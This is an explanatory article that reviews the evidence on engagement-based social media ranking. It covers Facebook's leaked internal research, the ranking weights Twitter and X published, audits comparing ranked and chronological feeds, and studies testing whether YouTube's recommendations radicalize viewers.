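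Lost engagement was only one of the objections. Joel Kaplan, Facebook's policy chief, worried about the effect on publishers with enthusiastic followings. Another objection was political. Facebook's staff had found more far-right than far-left accounts and publishers in the United States, so even limiting clickbait affected conservative material more. Kaplan said he had approved some changes and was trying to bring rigour to the process. Another group of employees, the Common Ground team, warned in mid-2018 that its own proposals for reducing polarization might lower engagement, and called some of them "antigrowth". The team later disbanded.

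### Recommendations and extremist groups

The most quoted number from the leaks is about group recommendations, not the order of posts in the news feed, and it is older than MSI. In a 2016 presentation, the Facebook researcher and sociologist Monica Lee reported extremist content in more than a third of large German political groups on the site. The presentation also includes the statement that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools". Most of this activity came from two features that suggest groups, "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover".

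The 64 percent figure is a share of joins, so it doesn't show how many people joined or how many would have found the groups anyway. Suppose 10,000 people joined extremist groups, 6,400 of them through a suggestion. If half of those 6,400 would otherwise have searched for a similar group, the recommender added 3,200 members. The share for ordinary groups would also be useful. If suggestions accounted for 64 percent of joins to gardening groups too, the software wasn't promoting extremist groups more than others, though it was still supplying them with members. Joining a group also isn't the same as being radicalized, because some new members may already have been extremists.

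Even so, the presentation concluded that Facebook's recommendation systems "grow the problem", and executives had this warning years before the public did. A 2018 slide made a broader accusation: "Our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness." Horwitz and Seetharaman quote no measurement to support this, so it is better evidence of what some employees believed than of what the feed did. The same research programme found that some groups, often built around hobbies, brought people from different backgrounds together constructively.

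Facebook told the Journal in 2020 that it was "not the same company" as in 2016 and had strengthened its policies against harmful content. In February of that year, Zuckerberg had said Facebook tried not to recommend groups that were polarizing or broke its rules.

### Teenagers on Instagram, and a week without Facebook

The Facebook Files also covered Instagram's research on teenage girls. In the best-known finding, 32 percent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. According to an internal slide from 2019, Instagram made body-image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook objected that the figure covered only girls who had reported such issues, and that some of the research involved just 40 teenagers. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems on one slide, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who were struggling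 said Instagram helped than said it made things worse.

Both sides relied on girls' own judgments about what caused their feelings. A girl can report that she feels bad after looking at Instagram, but she can't know how she would have felt without it. The answers also don't show whether any effect came from the ranking or from the photographs themselves. Still, they gave the company a reason to look further.

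Meta ran a more direct test on Facebook in 2020, called Project Mercury. Jacobs's *Meta shut down an internal study* describes how the company worked with the survey firm Nielsen and asked selected users to deactivate their accounts for a week. Those who did reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The result became public in November 2025 through a court filing by US school districts, reported in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). According to the filing, Meta called off further work and decided internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. One employee disagreed, insisting that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison.

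According to Fast Company, Stone responded publicly that the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects". Participants knew they had left Facebook, and those who had read that it makes people unhappy might have expected to feel better and reported that they did. This criticism is reasonable, but it applies to every deactivation experiment, because participants always know they have quit. The company could have tested this explanation by checking whether the benefit was larger among people who expected one.

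The sentence quoted from the internal documents gives the direction of the change but not its size, so it can't show how harmful Facebook was. It also concerns the whole platform, not just the ranking. The episode is stronger evidence about Meta's conduct, since the company did not publish an unfavourable result from its own study.

### What product teams measured

The states that took Meta to trial in Oakland in August 2026 used internal documents to argue that the company had aimed its products at keeping teenagers online. In *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off*, Ruwitch (2026) reports that the states' lawyer cited a 2016 email calling "teen time spent" the overall company goal for Instagram. She also cited a study of children aged about 10 to 12, "Long Term Retention: The Young Ones Are The Best Ones", which concluded that people who start using the platforms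 earlier are more likely to stay and to generate revenue. Early starters may differ from other children in ways that would keep them online anyway, but the study shows that someone at Meta was measuring the commercial value of users below its official minimum age of 13.

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, told the US Senate in 2023 that the company knew its platforms harmed children and teenagers and failed to act. He later testified in Oakland about how Meta designed its products. He said the company concentrated on how often and how long people used them, even when this was bad for their mental well-being (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). He said it did so because it earns nothing from people who have stepped away.

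Béjar's account fits the 2016 email and Zuckerberg's condition on MSI. It fits the 2018 ranking change less well, because Facebook accepted a fall in time spent to get more comments and more daily users. The company was still reluctant to give up engagement overall.

Meta denied the states' allegations. It told KQED (*Meta Faces Up to $1.4 Trillion Reckoning*) that it had listened to parents, worked with experts and conducted in-depth research. In September 2024, after the period most of these documents cover, it launched a version of Instagram for users aged 13 to 17, with content filters, screen-time limits and tools for parents. Child safety experts and some former employees call such features window dressing. Either way, a 2016 email is weak evidence about Instagram today.

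### The code that Twitter and X published

Twitter's March 2023 release came from the company itself, so it avoids the problem of selective leaks. It included the weights in the engagement formula, which no major platform had published before. According to Narayanan, Twitter had to publish the weights separately because engineers adjust them too often to keep them in the code. X published a new set in August 2026, which Social Media Today lists. The table shows some of the weights from both years and how they would affect the two posts in the dog owner's feed, using the same invented probabilities as before and counting a share as a repost.

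| | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Report | about −369 | −234 |
| Score of the pruning guide | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Score of the dog remark | 1.12 | 0.44 |

Under the 2023 weights, given in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) and the newsletter helloai, the remark scores more than four times as high as the guide. Under the 2026 weights, it still scores more than twice as high. But these scores leave out the chance that she reports the remark. With the 2026 weights, a predicted chance of a report of about 1 in 900 would be enough to put the guide first. A published weight alone is therefore little evidence of whether a feed rewards provocation, because the result also depends on what the model predicts for each user.

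JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights apply to predictions, not to reports a post has already received. Rare actions need large weights to affect the score at all. People who divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes misread the weights.

In 2023 Narayanan was pleased that Twitter's formula seemed to ignore how long people look at a post, because ranking on viewing time would favour trashy content that people can't help staring at. The August 2026 code includes predicted viewing time, with a weight of 0.004 per second. At that weight, ten seconds would add 0.04 to a post's score, as much as an 8 percent chance of a like. JOPR cautions that the real contribution depends on how the model scales its predictions.

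The same code raises the weight of a reply from 5 to 20 for original posts by people who follow each other. Facebook's 2018 formula also adjusted its points according to the relationship between users.

Li and Gao's data give reason to doubt that cutting the weight on replies would calm the feed. They compared tweets about the 2024 US election that had received the same total engagement. Replies made up 33 percent of the replies, reposts and quotes on tweets linking to low-credibility sources, against 46 percent on tweets linking to high-credibility ones. In their simulation of Twitter's ranking, X's new weights made no statistically significant difference to the gap in exposure between the two kinds of tweet. Of the 2,083 sets of weights they tried, 74 percent widened the gap.

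Lowering a tweet's whole score when the model expected few replies or quotes worked better, and cut the low-credibility tweets' share of exposure by up to about 8 percent. However, Li and Gao treat replies as a sign of thought, and both the dog owner's angry reply and the 16,000 comments on BuzzFeed's list would count. Their result concerns the credibility of sources, and a rule that favours replies could still favour hostility.

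Published code also has gaps. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the feed through roughly 615,000 lines of code that X had released by 2025. All 30 ranking weights in that version were set to zero by default, and the real values were stored elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer also found 13 places where working code depended on something X had left out. Several involved Grok, X's language model, which can label posts as spam or low quality, but the release doesn't define either label.

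They could still follow some changes over time. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of posts from accounts with a blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. By 2025 those boosts had been removed or no longer ran. The ranking model still received each author's verification status, but how this affected rankings is unknown.

X added the missing weights in its August 2026 release, and its product chief, Keith Coleman, said outsiders could run the ranker themselves, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Outsiders still can't confirm that the code X publishes is the code it uses. Even if it is, Narayanan argues, learning how users and the algorithm affect each other takes extensive research and experiments.

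## Audits comparing what feeds show with what users say they want

The dog remark outranked the pruning guide under both published formulas, but the probabilities in that example were invented. To find out what real feeds favour, researchers audit them by recording the posts that the ranking picks for a person and comparing them with another selection for the same person, usually her chronological feed. She follows the same accounts in both cases, so her choice of accounts can't explain the difference. Simply counting popular posts wouldn't rule out that explanation, since angry posts may get more likes only because many people follow the accounts that post them.

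Companies can run these audits using their own logs. Outsiders usually recruit volunteers to install a browser extension that copies their feeds, or they run fake accounts, which are easier to control but may not behave like people. In *Auditing the audits*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024) simulated a Twitter-like feed for accounts that followed different numbers of others. When accounts followed between 10 and 100 others, the typical tweet in the chronological feed was nearly three hours old. When the number followed varied realistically across accounts, it was 47 minutes old, because three-quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150 accounts. Audits whose fake accounts follow too few others can therefore use an unrealistic chronological feed as their baseline.

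### Which politicians Twitter's ranking favoured

Twitter ran the first large audit of this kind on itself. When it introduced ranking in 2016, it left a random 1 percent of users on the chronological feed. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, a team that included Twitter staff, compared this group with users of the ranked feed between April and August 2020. They tracked tweets from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries. For each party they calculated

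amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw its tweets) / (share of chronological-feed users who saw them) − 1

An amplification of 0 percent means that a party had equal reach on the ranked and chronological feeds, and 100 percent means that ranking doubled its reach. In Canada the figure was 167 percent for the Conservatives and 43 percent for the Liberals. In the United Kingdom it was 176 percent for the Conservatives and 112 percent for Labour. The largest mainstream party of the right gained more than its rival on the left in six of the seven countries, and in Germany the difference was not significant. Parties of the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate ones, which is evidence against the idea that the ranking favoured extremists. These figures probably understate the effect of ranking, because people on the chronological feed still saw posts that users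 of the ranked feed had retweeted.

Huszár and colleagues pooled all the users in a country, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that this hides which users saw which politicians. Suppose a country has 100 left-wing and 100 right-wing users, and nobody sees politicians from the other side. Ranking raises the number of left-wing users who see a left-wing politician from 40 to 48, and the number of right-wing users who see a right-wing one from 40 to 64. The pooled amplification is 20 percent for the left and 60 percent for the right, even though left-wing users don't see any more right-wing tweets than before.

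Without Twitter's data, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained a model on the likes and retweets of volunteers and used it to rank feeds for 6,363 French accounts. With all users pooled, the right again gained more than the left. When they grouped users by political leaning, most groups saw more of their own side. Far-left users, for example, saw 42 percent more tweets from Communist members of parliament and 31 percent fewer from the centrist party LREM. They also saw more of some far-right politicians, who shared their hostility to elites.

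The simulation ignored replies, so it could have missed politicians whom users like to argue with. The pattern was also less consistent in real feeds. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) compared the feeds of 463 French volunteers with everything posted by the accounts they followed. Left-wing users saw more of their own side, but centre-right users saw 24 percent less of theirs and 88 percent more from accounts further to the right. Only 33 volunteers were centre-right, so this exception is uncertain. The later work does not overturn the finding that the right had an advantage across all users combined, but it weakens the claim that Twitter was pushing right-wing politicians on everyone.

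Ranking also raised the share of tweets containing insults, threats or obscenities by 49 percent, from about 2.2 percent of all posts by followed accounts to roughly 3.3 percent of the volunteers' ranked feeds. That is about one extra toxic tweet in every ninety. Finding out whether users minded requires asking them.

### What users thought of the tweets

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed at the same moment. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, reporting what emotions the author of each tweet expressed, what emotions they felt themselves, and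 whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side and whether the tweet made them feel better or worse about people on the left and the right.

According to Milli and colleagues, 62 percent of the political tweets in the ranked feed expressed anger, against 52 percent in the chronological one, and 44 percent expressed hostility to the other side, against 37 percent. Readers of the ranked tweets reported feeling angrier but also slightly happier, and they felt worse about their political opponents. The sample was young and about three-quarters of it leaned Democratic, but the worse feelings about opponents appeared among left-leaning and right-leaning users separately. The ranked feed also contained more anger and hostility when the language model GPT-4, rather than the participants, labelled the tweets.

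Overall, participants wanted to see tweets like 65 percent of those in the ranked feed and 63 percent of those in the chronological feed. For political tweets, they wanted a smaller share of the ranked ones than of the chronological ones (56 versus 60 percent) and rejected a larger share (22 versus 16 percent).

Right-leaning tweets also made up a larger share of the political tweets in left-leaning users' ranked feeds (16 percent) than in their chronological feeds (8 percent). For right-leaning users, left-leaning tweets made up 21 percent in both. The opinion models that assume people engage only with views they share would not have predicted these results.

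Milli and colleagues then sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's own ratings and kept the top ten. In another version, they also deducted half a point from any tweet hostile to the other side, which in effect only broke ties between tweets with the same rating. The table gives each feed's difference from the chronological feed in standard deviations, based on how much chronological feeds differ from one person to another. A 0.47 s.d. change in a feed's anger is therefore not comparable with a 0.47 s.d. change in someone's mood.

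| | Twitter's ranking | Users' ratings | Ratings, less hostility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anger expressed by authors | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Hostility to the other side | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Readers' happiness | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Readers' feelings about their opponents | −0.17 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | 0.06 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Ranking by users' ratings removed most of the extra anger and hostility, mainly by dropping tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents still appeared in 33 percent of political tweets, compared with 34 percent under Twitter's ranking. Giving people what they ask for therefore risks creating an echo chamber. Deducting points for hostility cut the share of attacks on opponents to 17 percent and satisfied users just as well.

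The gain of 1.1 s.d. in the bottom row overstates what a platform could achieve, because the researchers sorted the tweets by the same answers they then used to measure the gain. A platform would have to predict those answers, and such predictions can be weak. But a platform could choose from far more than twenty tweets, perhaps including civil ones from the other side.

### Users' values and the replies they write

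Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, started from what people care about in life rather than their opinions of particular posts. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, who reported their priorities among 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security. The researchers collected two feeds from each user: "Following", which contains posts from followed accounts, and "For You", which X's algorithm selects. A language model trained on human judgments labelled the values in each post. The researchers then estimated which values made a followed account's post more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

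They compared users' priorities with these results using rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated. Posts from followed accounts matched users' values fairly well, at 0.30. The values that X amplified had a slightly negative correlation with users' values, at −0.15. The table shows the figures by party, along with the values in posts that users liked, reposted or replied to over the next 24 hours.

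| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts by followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts amplified by X | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

A second study by the same team again found a mismatch for Democrats (−0.20) but a very slight match for Republicans (0.04). Users of both parties thought X's choices matched their values more closely than those choices actually did.

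Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to posts they object to. Twitter's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a Democrat who argued with conservative posts could have led the system to show her more of them. The direct evidence for this is thin. It covers 149 people, and only about 65 of their 961 likes, reposts and replies (6.8 percent) were replies. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether replies caused the mismatch.

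Part of the mismatch may arise simply because, across all users, X amplified posts about tradition, security and obeying rules, and demoted posts about caring and dependability. The feed would then count as misaligned for anyone who values caring above tradition, even if X had learned nothing about what provokes them. Epstein told 404 Media that X might have more right-wing content, or that Democrats might engage more often with posts they disagree with (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026).

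The best support for the role of replies came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. According to 404 Media, he responded to the study by writing that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait" in people's feeds. He added that the company had boosted predicted replies to friends' posts the month before and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. His statement is the only evidence given for the size of that drop, but he had little reason to invent the original problem.

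Likes and reposts made up more than 90 percent of the engagement in the study, and for both parties they matched users' values. These figures do not support Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, which describes the study as finding that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants set up feeds according to the values they wanted to see, and the resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking. Epstein and colleagues found a slightly negative relation.

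### Does an unwanted post harm the person who sees it?

The claim that users do not want what ranked feeds show them is only partly true. Milli and colleagues' participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall and objected more only to the political ones. Critics often go further and conclude that the feeds harm users.

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, and in Twitter's own experiments, ranking made people spend more time on the site. Survey answers may describe who someone would like to be, or express a view about society. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults' choices for an ideal feed partly reflected concern about what other people should see.

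Idealized answers can't be the whole explanation, though. Milli and colleagues' participants rated particular tweets and kept tweets that attacked their opponents, which people trying to look good would be unlikely to do. Behaviour is also an ambiguous guide to interest. In Epstein and colleagues' data, likes and reposts agreed with users' stated values but replies often did not, so what a company infers about users' interests depends on which behaviour it counts.

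The comparison also depends on the baseline. A chronological feed shows more posts from accounts that post constantly. Reuters appeared 532 times in the chronological feeds that Milli and colleagues collected and only 14 times in the ranked ones, so part of the difference in anger may be the difference between news headlines and personal posts. Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared 151 times in the chronological feeds and 1,387 times in the ranked ones. The technology newsletter Platformer alleged at the time that Twitter was artificially boosting his tweets, which he denied. If Twitter was doing so, some of what the audit recorded came from that boost and not from engagement-based ranking.

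Other flaws in the baseline would hide an effect of ranking. Years of ranking have already shaped the chronological feed, because people follow accounts that the ranking has shown them and authors learn to write what it promotes.

Even a perfect measure of what users want would not measure harm. Someone may be better off for seeing a flood warning or a good argument from the other side, even if they didn't want to read it. Posts that users do want can also harm them. The feed built from users' own ratings left them feeling worse about their opponents than the chronological feed did. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference on this point between that feed and Twitter's, so most of the effect that worries critics of polarization remained when users got what they asked for.

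That effect was an immediate reaction, reported right after participants read a tweet and were asked about their feelings toward each side. For 59 percent of the ranked political tweets, they reported no change in how they felt about their opponents. Small reactions could add up over thousands of tweets or fade within minutes. To find out, researchers have to change people's feeds and question them later. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigning X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks.

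## The YouTube radicalization claim: test accounts and browsing records

The best-known accusation against a recommender system is that YouTube's recommendations lead ordinary viewers, video by video, to extremism. This claim concerns change over time, whereas audits of Twitter compared two feeds at the same moment.

### The claim and its parts

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the claim famous in *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (2018), an essay for the New York Times. She wrote that after she watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies to check some quotations, YouTube began to recommend and autoplay white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. When she opened a second account and watched Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, YouTube began to recommend left-wing conspiracy theories about the attacks of 11 September. Videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. She concluded that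 YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century", and suggested that its algorithm had learned that extreme material keeps people watching.

Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called her exercise unscientific but noted that the Wall Street Journal had reached similar conclusions. The Journal, with help from Guillaume Chaslot, a former engineer on YouTube's recommendations whom Google had fired in 2013, found that people who searched for information on the flu vaccine were recommended anti-vaccination conspiracy videos. Later that year the research institute Data & Society published a report, covered in CJR's *YouTube’s secret life as an engine for right-wing radicalization* (2018), that put more weight on right-wing video makers. They appeared on each other's shows, which could lead viewers from one to the next without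 any algorithm. In 2019 the New York Times told the story of Caleb Cain, who said that YouTube had radicalized him.

The claim has several parts that researchers can test separately: that YouTube recommends extreme videos, that it recommends them to people who have not looked for them, that those people watch them, and that their views change as a result. The claim also requires the recommendations to become more extreme as the viewer keeps watching, which researchers call a "rabbit hole". If YouTube only recommends more of the politics the viewer already likes, they call it a "filter bubble".

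### Commenters who moved

Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, looked for people who had moved from milder to more extreme channels. They collected 72 million comments from 349 channels, most of them in three groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" is a loose set of academics and podcast hosts, such as Jordan Peterson and Joe Rogan, who discuss contentious subjects like race and IQ. The "alt-lite" flirts with white supremacist ideas but disowns the ideology, which the "alt-right" embraces. The other 68 channels, used for comparison, belonged to ordinary media outlets.

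Viewing histories are private, so the researchers used comments as a sign of what people watched. They tracked people who in 2017 had commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or alt-lite videos. Of those they could follow into 2018, about 12 percent, or more than 60,000 people, commented on an alt-right video that year. The figure was at most about 5 percent for people who had commented only on media channels. Roughly 40 percent of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 had at first commented only on videos from the two milder groups. Few of them commented to argue, since only 5 of the 900 comments the researchers checked by hand criticized the video.

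This is good evidence that people moved from milder channels to more extreme ones, but not that YouTube caused the move. The most popular channel in the milder alt-lite had 727 million views, compared with 62 million for the most popular alt-right channel, so even someone who already held extreme views would probably have found the alt-lite first. The alt-right channels also published little before 2016, so their early sympathizers had few videos to comment on.

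Ribeiro and colleagues therefore also collected more than 2 million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated users who followed them at random. About 1 in 25 simulated users who started from an alt-lite channel and followed five recommendations of other channels came across the alt-right. For video recommendations, which are what viewers mostly see, the figure was about 1 in 2,000. Even that is probably too high, because the simulation ignored the three-quarters or more of video recommendations that led outside the channels in the study. However, the researchers were not logged in and had no viewing history, so they saw no personalized recommendations. They acknowledge that personalization "could reveal a completely different picture".

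### Test accounts with a history

Researchers can get personalized recommendations by giving an automated viewer, or "sock puppet", a history of watching political videos. *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 sock puppets. Each watched 100 videos for 30 seconds apiece, all from one of five political categories ranging from very left to very right. It then recorded its homepage and followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times in a row.

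The researchers scored each video by the politics of the people who tweeted about it. They counted the well-known partisan figures those people followed, L on the left and R on the right, and calculated

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

which runs from −1 to +1. If the people sharing a video followed 30 right-wing figures and 10 left-wing ones, its slant would be 0.5.

YouTube matched its recommendations to the bots' politics. The top homepage recommendation was a very-right video for 65.5 percent of the very-right bots and a very-left video for 58 percent of the very-left ones. But they barely grew more extreme. Over 20 recommendations, the average slant of very-right videos shown to very-right bots rose from 0.77 to 0.79, and that of very-left videos shown to very-left bots went from −0.75 to −0.79. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), an earlier draft of the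 same research, described the recommendations as "increasingly radical". The published version says the increases were not meaningful.

The slant score is a poor test of extremism, though, because it measures how one-sided a video's audience is. A routine campaign speech that only Republicans share could score as high as a white supremacist rant. The averages also cover only videos already beyond 0.6, so they have little room to rise.

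For that reason the researchers' count of "problematic" channels is more useful. These channels rose from 1.2 percent of recommendations at the first step to 2.5 percent at the tenth, and 36.1 percent of the bots encountered at least one. The last figure is high partly because each bot saw about 80 recommendations, so even a small share of problematic ones would reach many bots. The list of problematic channels also included the Intellectual Dark Web, socialists and religious conservatives, so one recommended Joe Rogan interview could have put a bot in the 36.1 percent. Over the whole trail, problematic channels made up about 1.4 percent of recommendations for very-right bots and 1 percent for centrist ones.

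Haroon and colleagues also saw signs of a right-wing bias. Bots whose history was 40 percent very left, 20 percent centrist and 40 percent very right got mostly right-wing homepage recommendations. Another audit from 2023 found something closer to the reverse. *YouTube’s recommendation system exhibits left-leaning bias, new study suggests* (Dolan, 2023) reports that YouTube tended to direct the audit's test users toward the centre, and moved them away from the far right faster than from the far left.

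*Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias* (2022) used real people's accounts, which have a more natural history than bots' accounts. Participants logged in and clicked on recommendations according to a fixed rule, such as always taking the first. Liberals and conservatives got different recommendations, and the gap grew as they kept clicking, but it was small. The researchers did not find that many people reached extreme videos.

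### What real viewers watched

Test accounts that follow a fixed rule show where the recommendations lead if people follow them, but not whether people do. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021) used browsing records from 309,813 Americans between January 2016 and December 2019, the years when critics made their accusations.

People who mainly watched far-right channels made up about 0.05 percent of users, and their number fell slightly after the end of 2016. But they watched more, and the far-right share of all viewing time rose from 0.17 to 0.30 percent. Scaled up to the whole country, the figures correspond to about 335,000 Americans watching at least one far-right video in an average month.

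If recommendations led people to the far right, far-right videos should be more common late in a session and in longer sessions. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found neither pattern, and in long sessions far-right videos were slightly more common near the start. This test could miss gradual radicalization, because sessions are short and 80 percent of them contained just one video. But if many people had moved to the far right over months, the far-right audience should have grown.

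The records also show which page people were on just before each video. People reached far-right videos from a page outside YouTube 41 percent of the time, from another YouTube video 36 percent and from YouTube's homepage 8 percent. So recommendations may have supplied as much as 44 percent of far-right views. For mainstream left-wing channels, the same upper limit is 51 percent. Facebook's internal figure on extremist groups had no such comparison.

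*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) used data from 1,181 Americans who were paid to install a browser extension. The extension recorded their activity between July and December 2020, and also what YouTube recommended to them. The study's "alternative" channels roughly correspond to the Intellectual Dark Web and similar "anti-woke" commentary, and its "extremist" channels to the far right.

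Most of the audience had signed up for what they watched. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85 percent of extremist views, and for alternative channels the figure was 93 percent. About half the views of both kinds came from links outside YouTube. Chen and colleagues then counted rabbit holes, adding one condition at a time:

| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
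| --- | --- | --- |
| The viewer followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It came from a more extreme type of channel than the previous video | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1 percent of participants went down a rabbit hole that ended at an extremist channel. One percent of 100 million viewers would still be a million people, although one such visit doesn't make anyone an extremist. Chen and colleagues call their figures a lower bound. Their strict definition of a rabbit hole leaves out anyone who had subscribed to a channel before the study because YouTube once recommended it.

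About half of the recommendations YouTube showed beside an alternative or extremist video were for another one. These recommendations were very rare beside mainstream news and all other videos, which made up 96 percent of viewing.

### Viewers who go looking

Both teams favour a demand-side explanation, in which people with extreme tastes look for extreme videos and YouTube is one of the places that supply them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compare the site to a large library that other websites send readers to. People in YouTube's far-right audience were about three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right sites elsewhere.

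Chen and colleagues had survey answers from 2018 for most of their participants, and hostility toward women in that survey predicted viewing in 2020. Their model predicts that people with the lowest hostility score watch less than half a minute of alternative videos a week and those with the highest watch more than six hours, though the second figure is very imprecise. The attitude came before the recorded viewing, which supports the demand-side account. But the researchers acknowledge that participants could have picked up the attitude from YouTube before 2018.

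Demand for the channels also doesn't excuse YouTube, which hosted them, recommended them to their fans and shared advertising revenue with some of their makers. YouTube could have done all of this without radicalizing anyone.

### Bots that stop choosing

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the algorithm's effect from the user's choices. They took the viewing histories of 125 real users, mostly heavy consumers of far-right videos, and had four bots copy each history for 60 videos. One bot then copied the user for 60 more. The other three followed only recommendations. One took the top video in the sidebar, another a random sidebar video, and the third a random homepage video.

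On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real users had. The difference was small for centrist users and largest for those who watched the most far-right material. In another experiment, bots switched from a far-right viewing history to a centrist one. Far-right videos almost vanished from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

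This is strong evidence that YouTube in early 2023 was not moving its most partisan viewers toward more extreme videos. It's weaker evidence for the researchers' conclusion that what these viewers watched reflected their own preferences. The real users also saw YouTube's recommendations and presumably followed some. A user who always picks the most extreme of 30 sidebar videos will end up with more extreme viewing than a bot that picks at random, even if every video he watches came from the sidebar. Most of the histories came from people who already watched far-right videos, so the experiment can't show how they started.

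### Testing slanted recommendations on people

None of these studies measured whether recommendations change anyone's mind. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with 8,883 people on a site built to look like YouTube, using real videos about gun control and the minimum wage.

In three of the experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose each next one from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. For a randomly chosen group, three of the four recommendations were on the same side as the video they had just watched. The rest got two from each side. The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole by assigning people to a sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level.

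The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable effect on opinions about policy, dislike of the other party or trust in the media. The questions could detect some effects, because the choice of opening video did affect moderates. Liu and colleagues also mention an experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudging people toward balanced news changed their viewing but not their attitudes.

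The sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, however, and an argument about the minimum wage is far less extreme than Holocaust denial. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on a small, vulnerable group. Their results count against the idea that slanted recommendations quickly polarize people in general, which is a broader claim than radicalization.

### Why the results differ

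Part of the disagreement comes from the way bots watch. Haroon and colleagues' bots always accepted the next recommendation, which real viewers often don't do. Bots can also get different recommendations from the ones real users get. *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* compared real users with automated methods that had no viewing history, and the real users got more pro-vaccine videos than the automated methods suggested. Starting from a World Health Organization video, the researchers found very few recommendations of anti-vaccine material. The Wall Street Journal had reported otherwise for flu vaccines, but YouTube had changed in the meantime.

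In 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline" content, videos that come close to breaking its rules. It later claimed that watch time from recommendations of such content and of harmful misinformation had fallen by 50 percent, and in another statement by 70 percent. The second figure covers only recommendations from channels the viewer did not subscribe to, so it leaves out the people who watch the most. Chen and colleagues wrote that nobody had independently evaluated either claim using records of what people watched. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube's recommendations, offers some outside support for a decline. It describes a study that tracked recommendations over time and found fewer conspiracy videos, though people who started from a conspiracy video were still recommended more of them.

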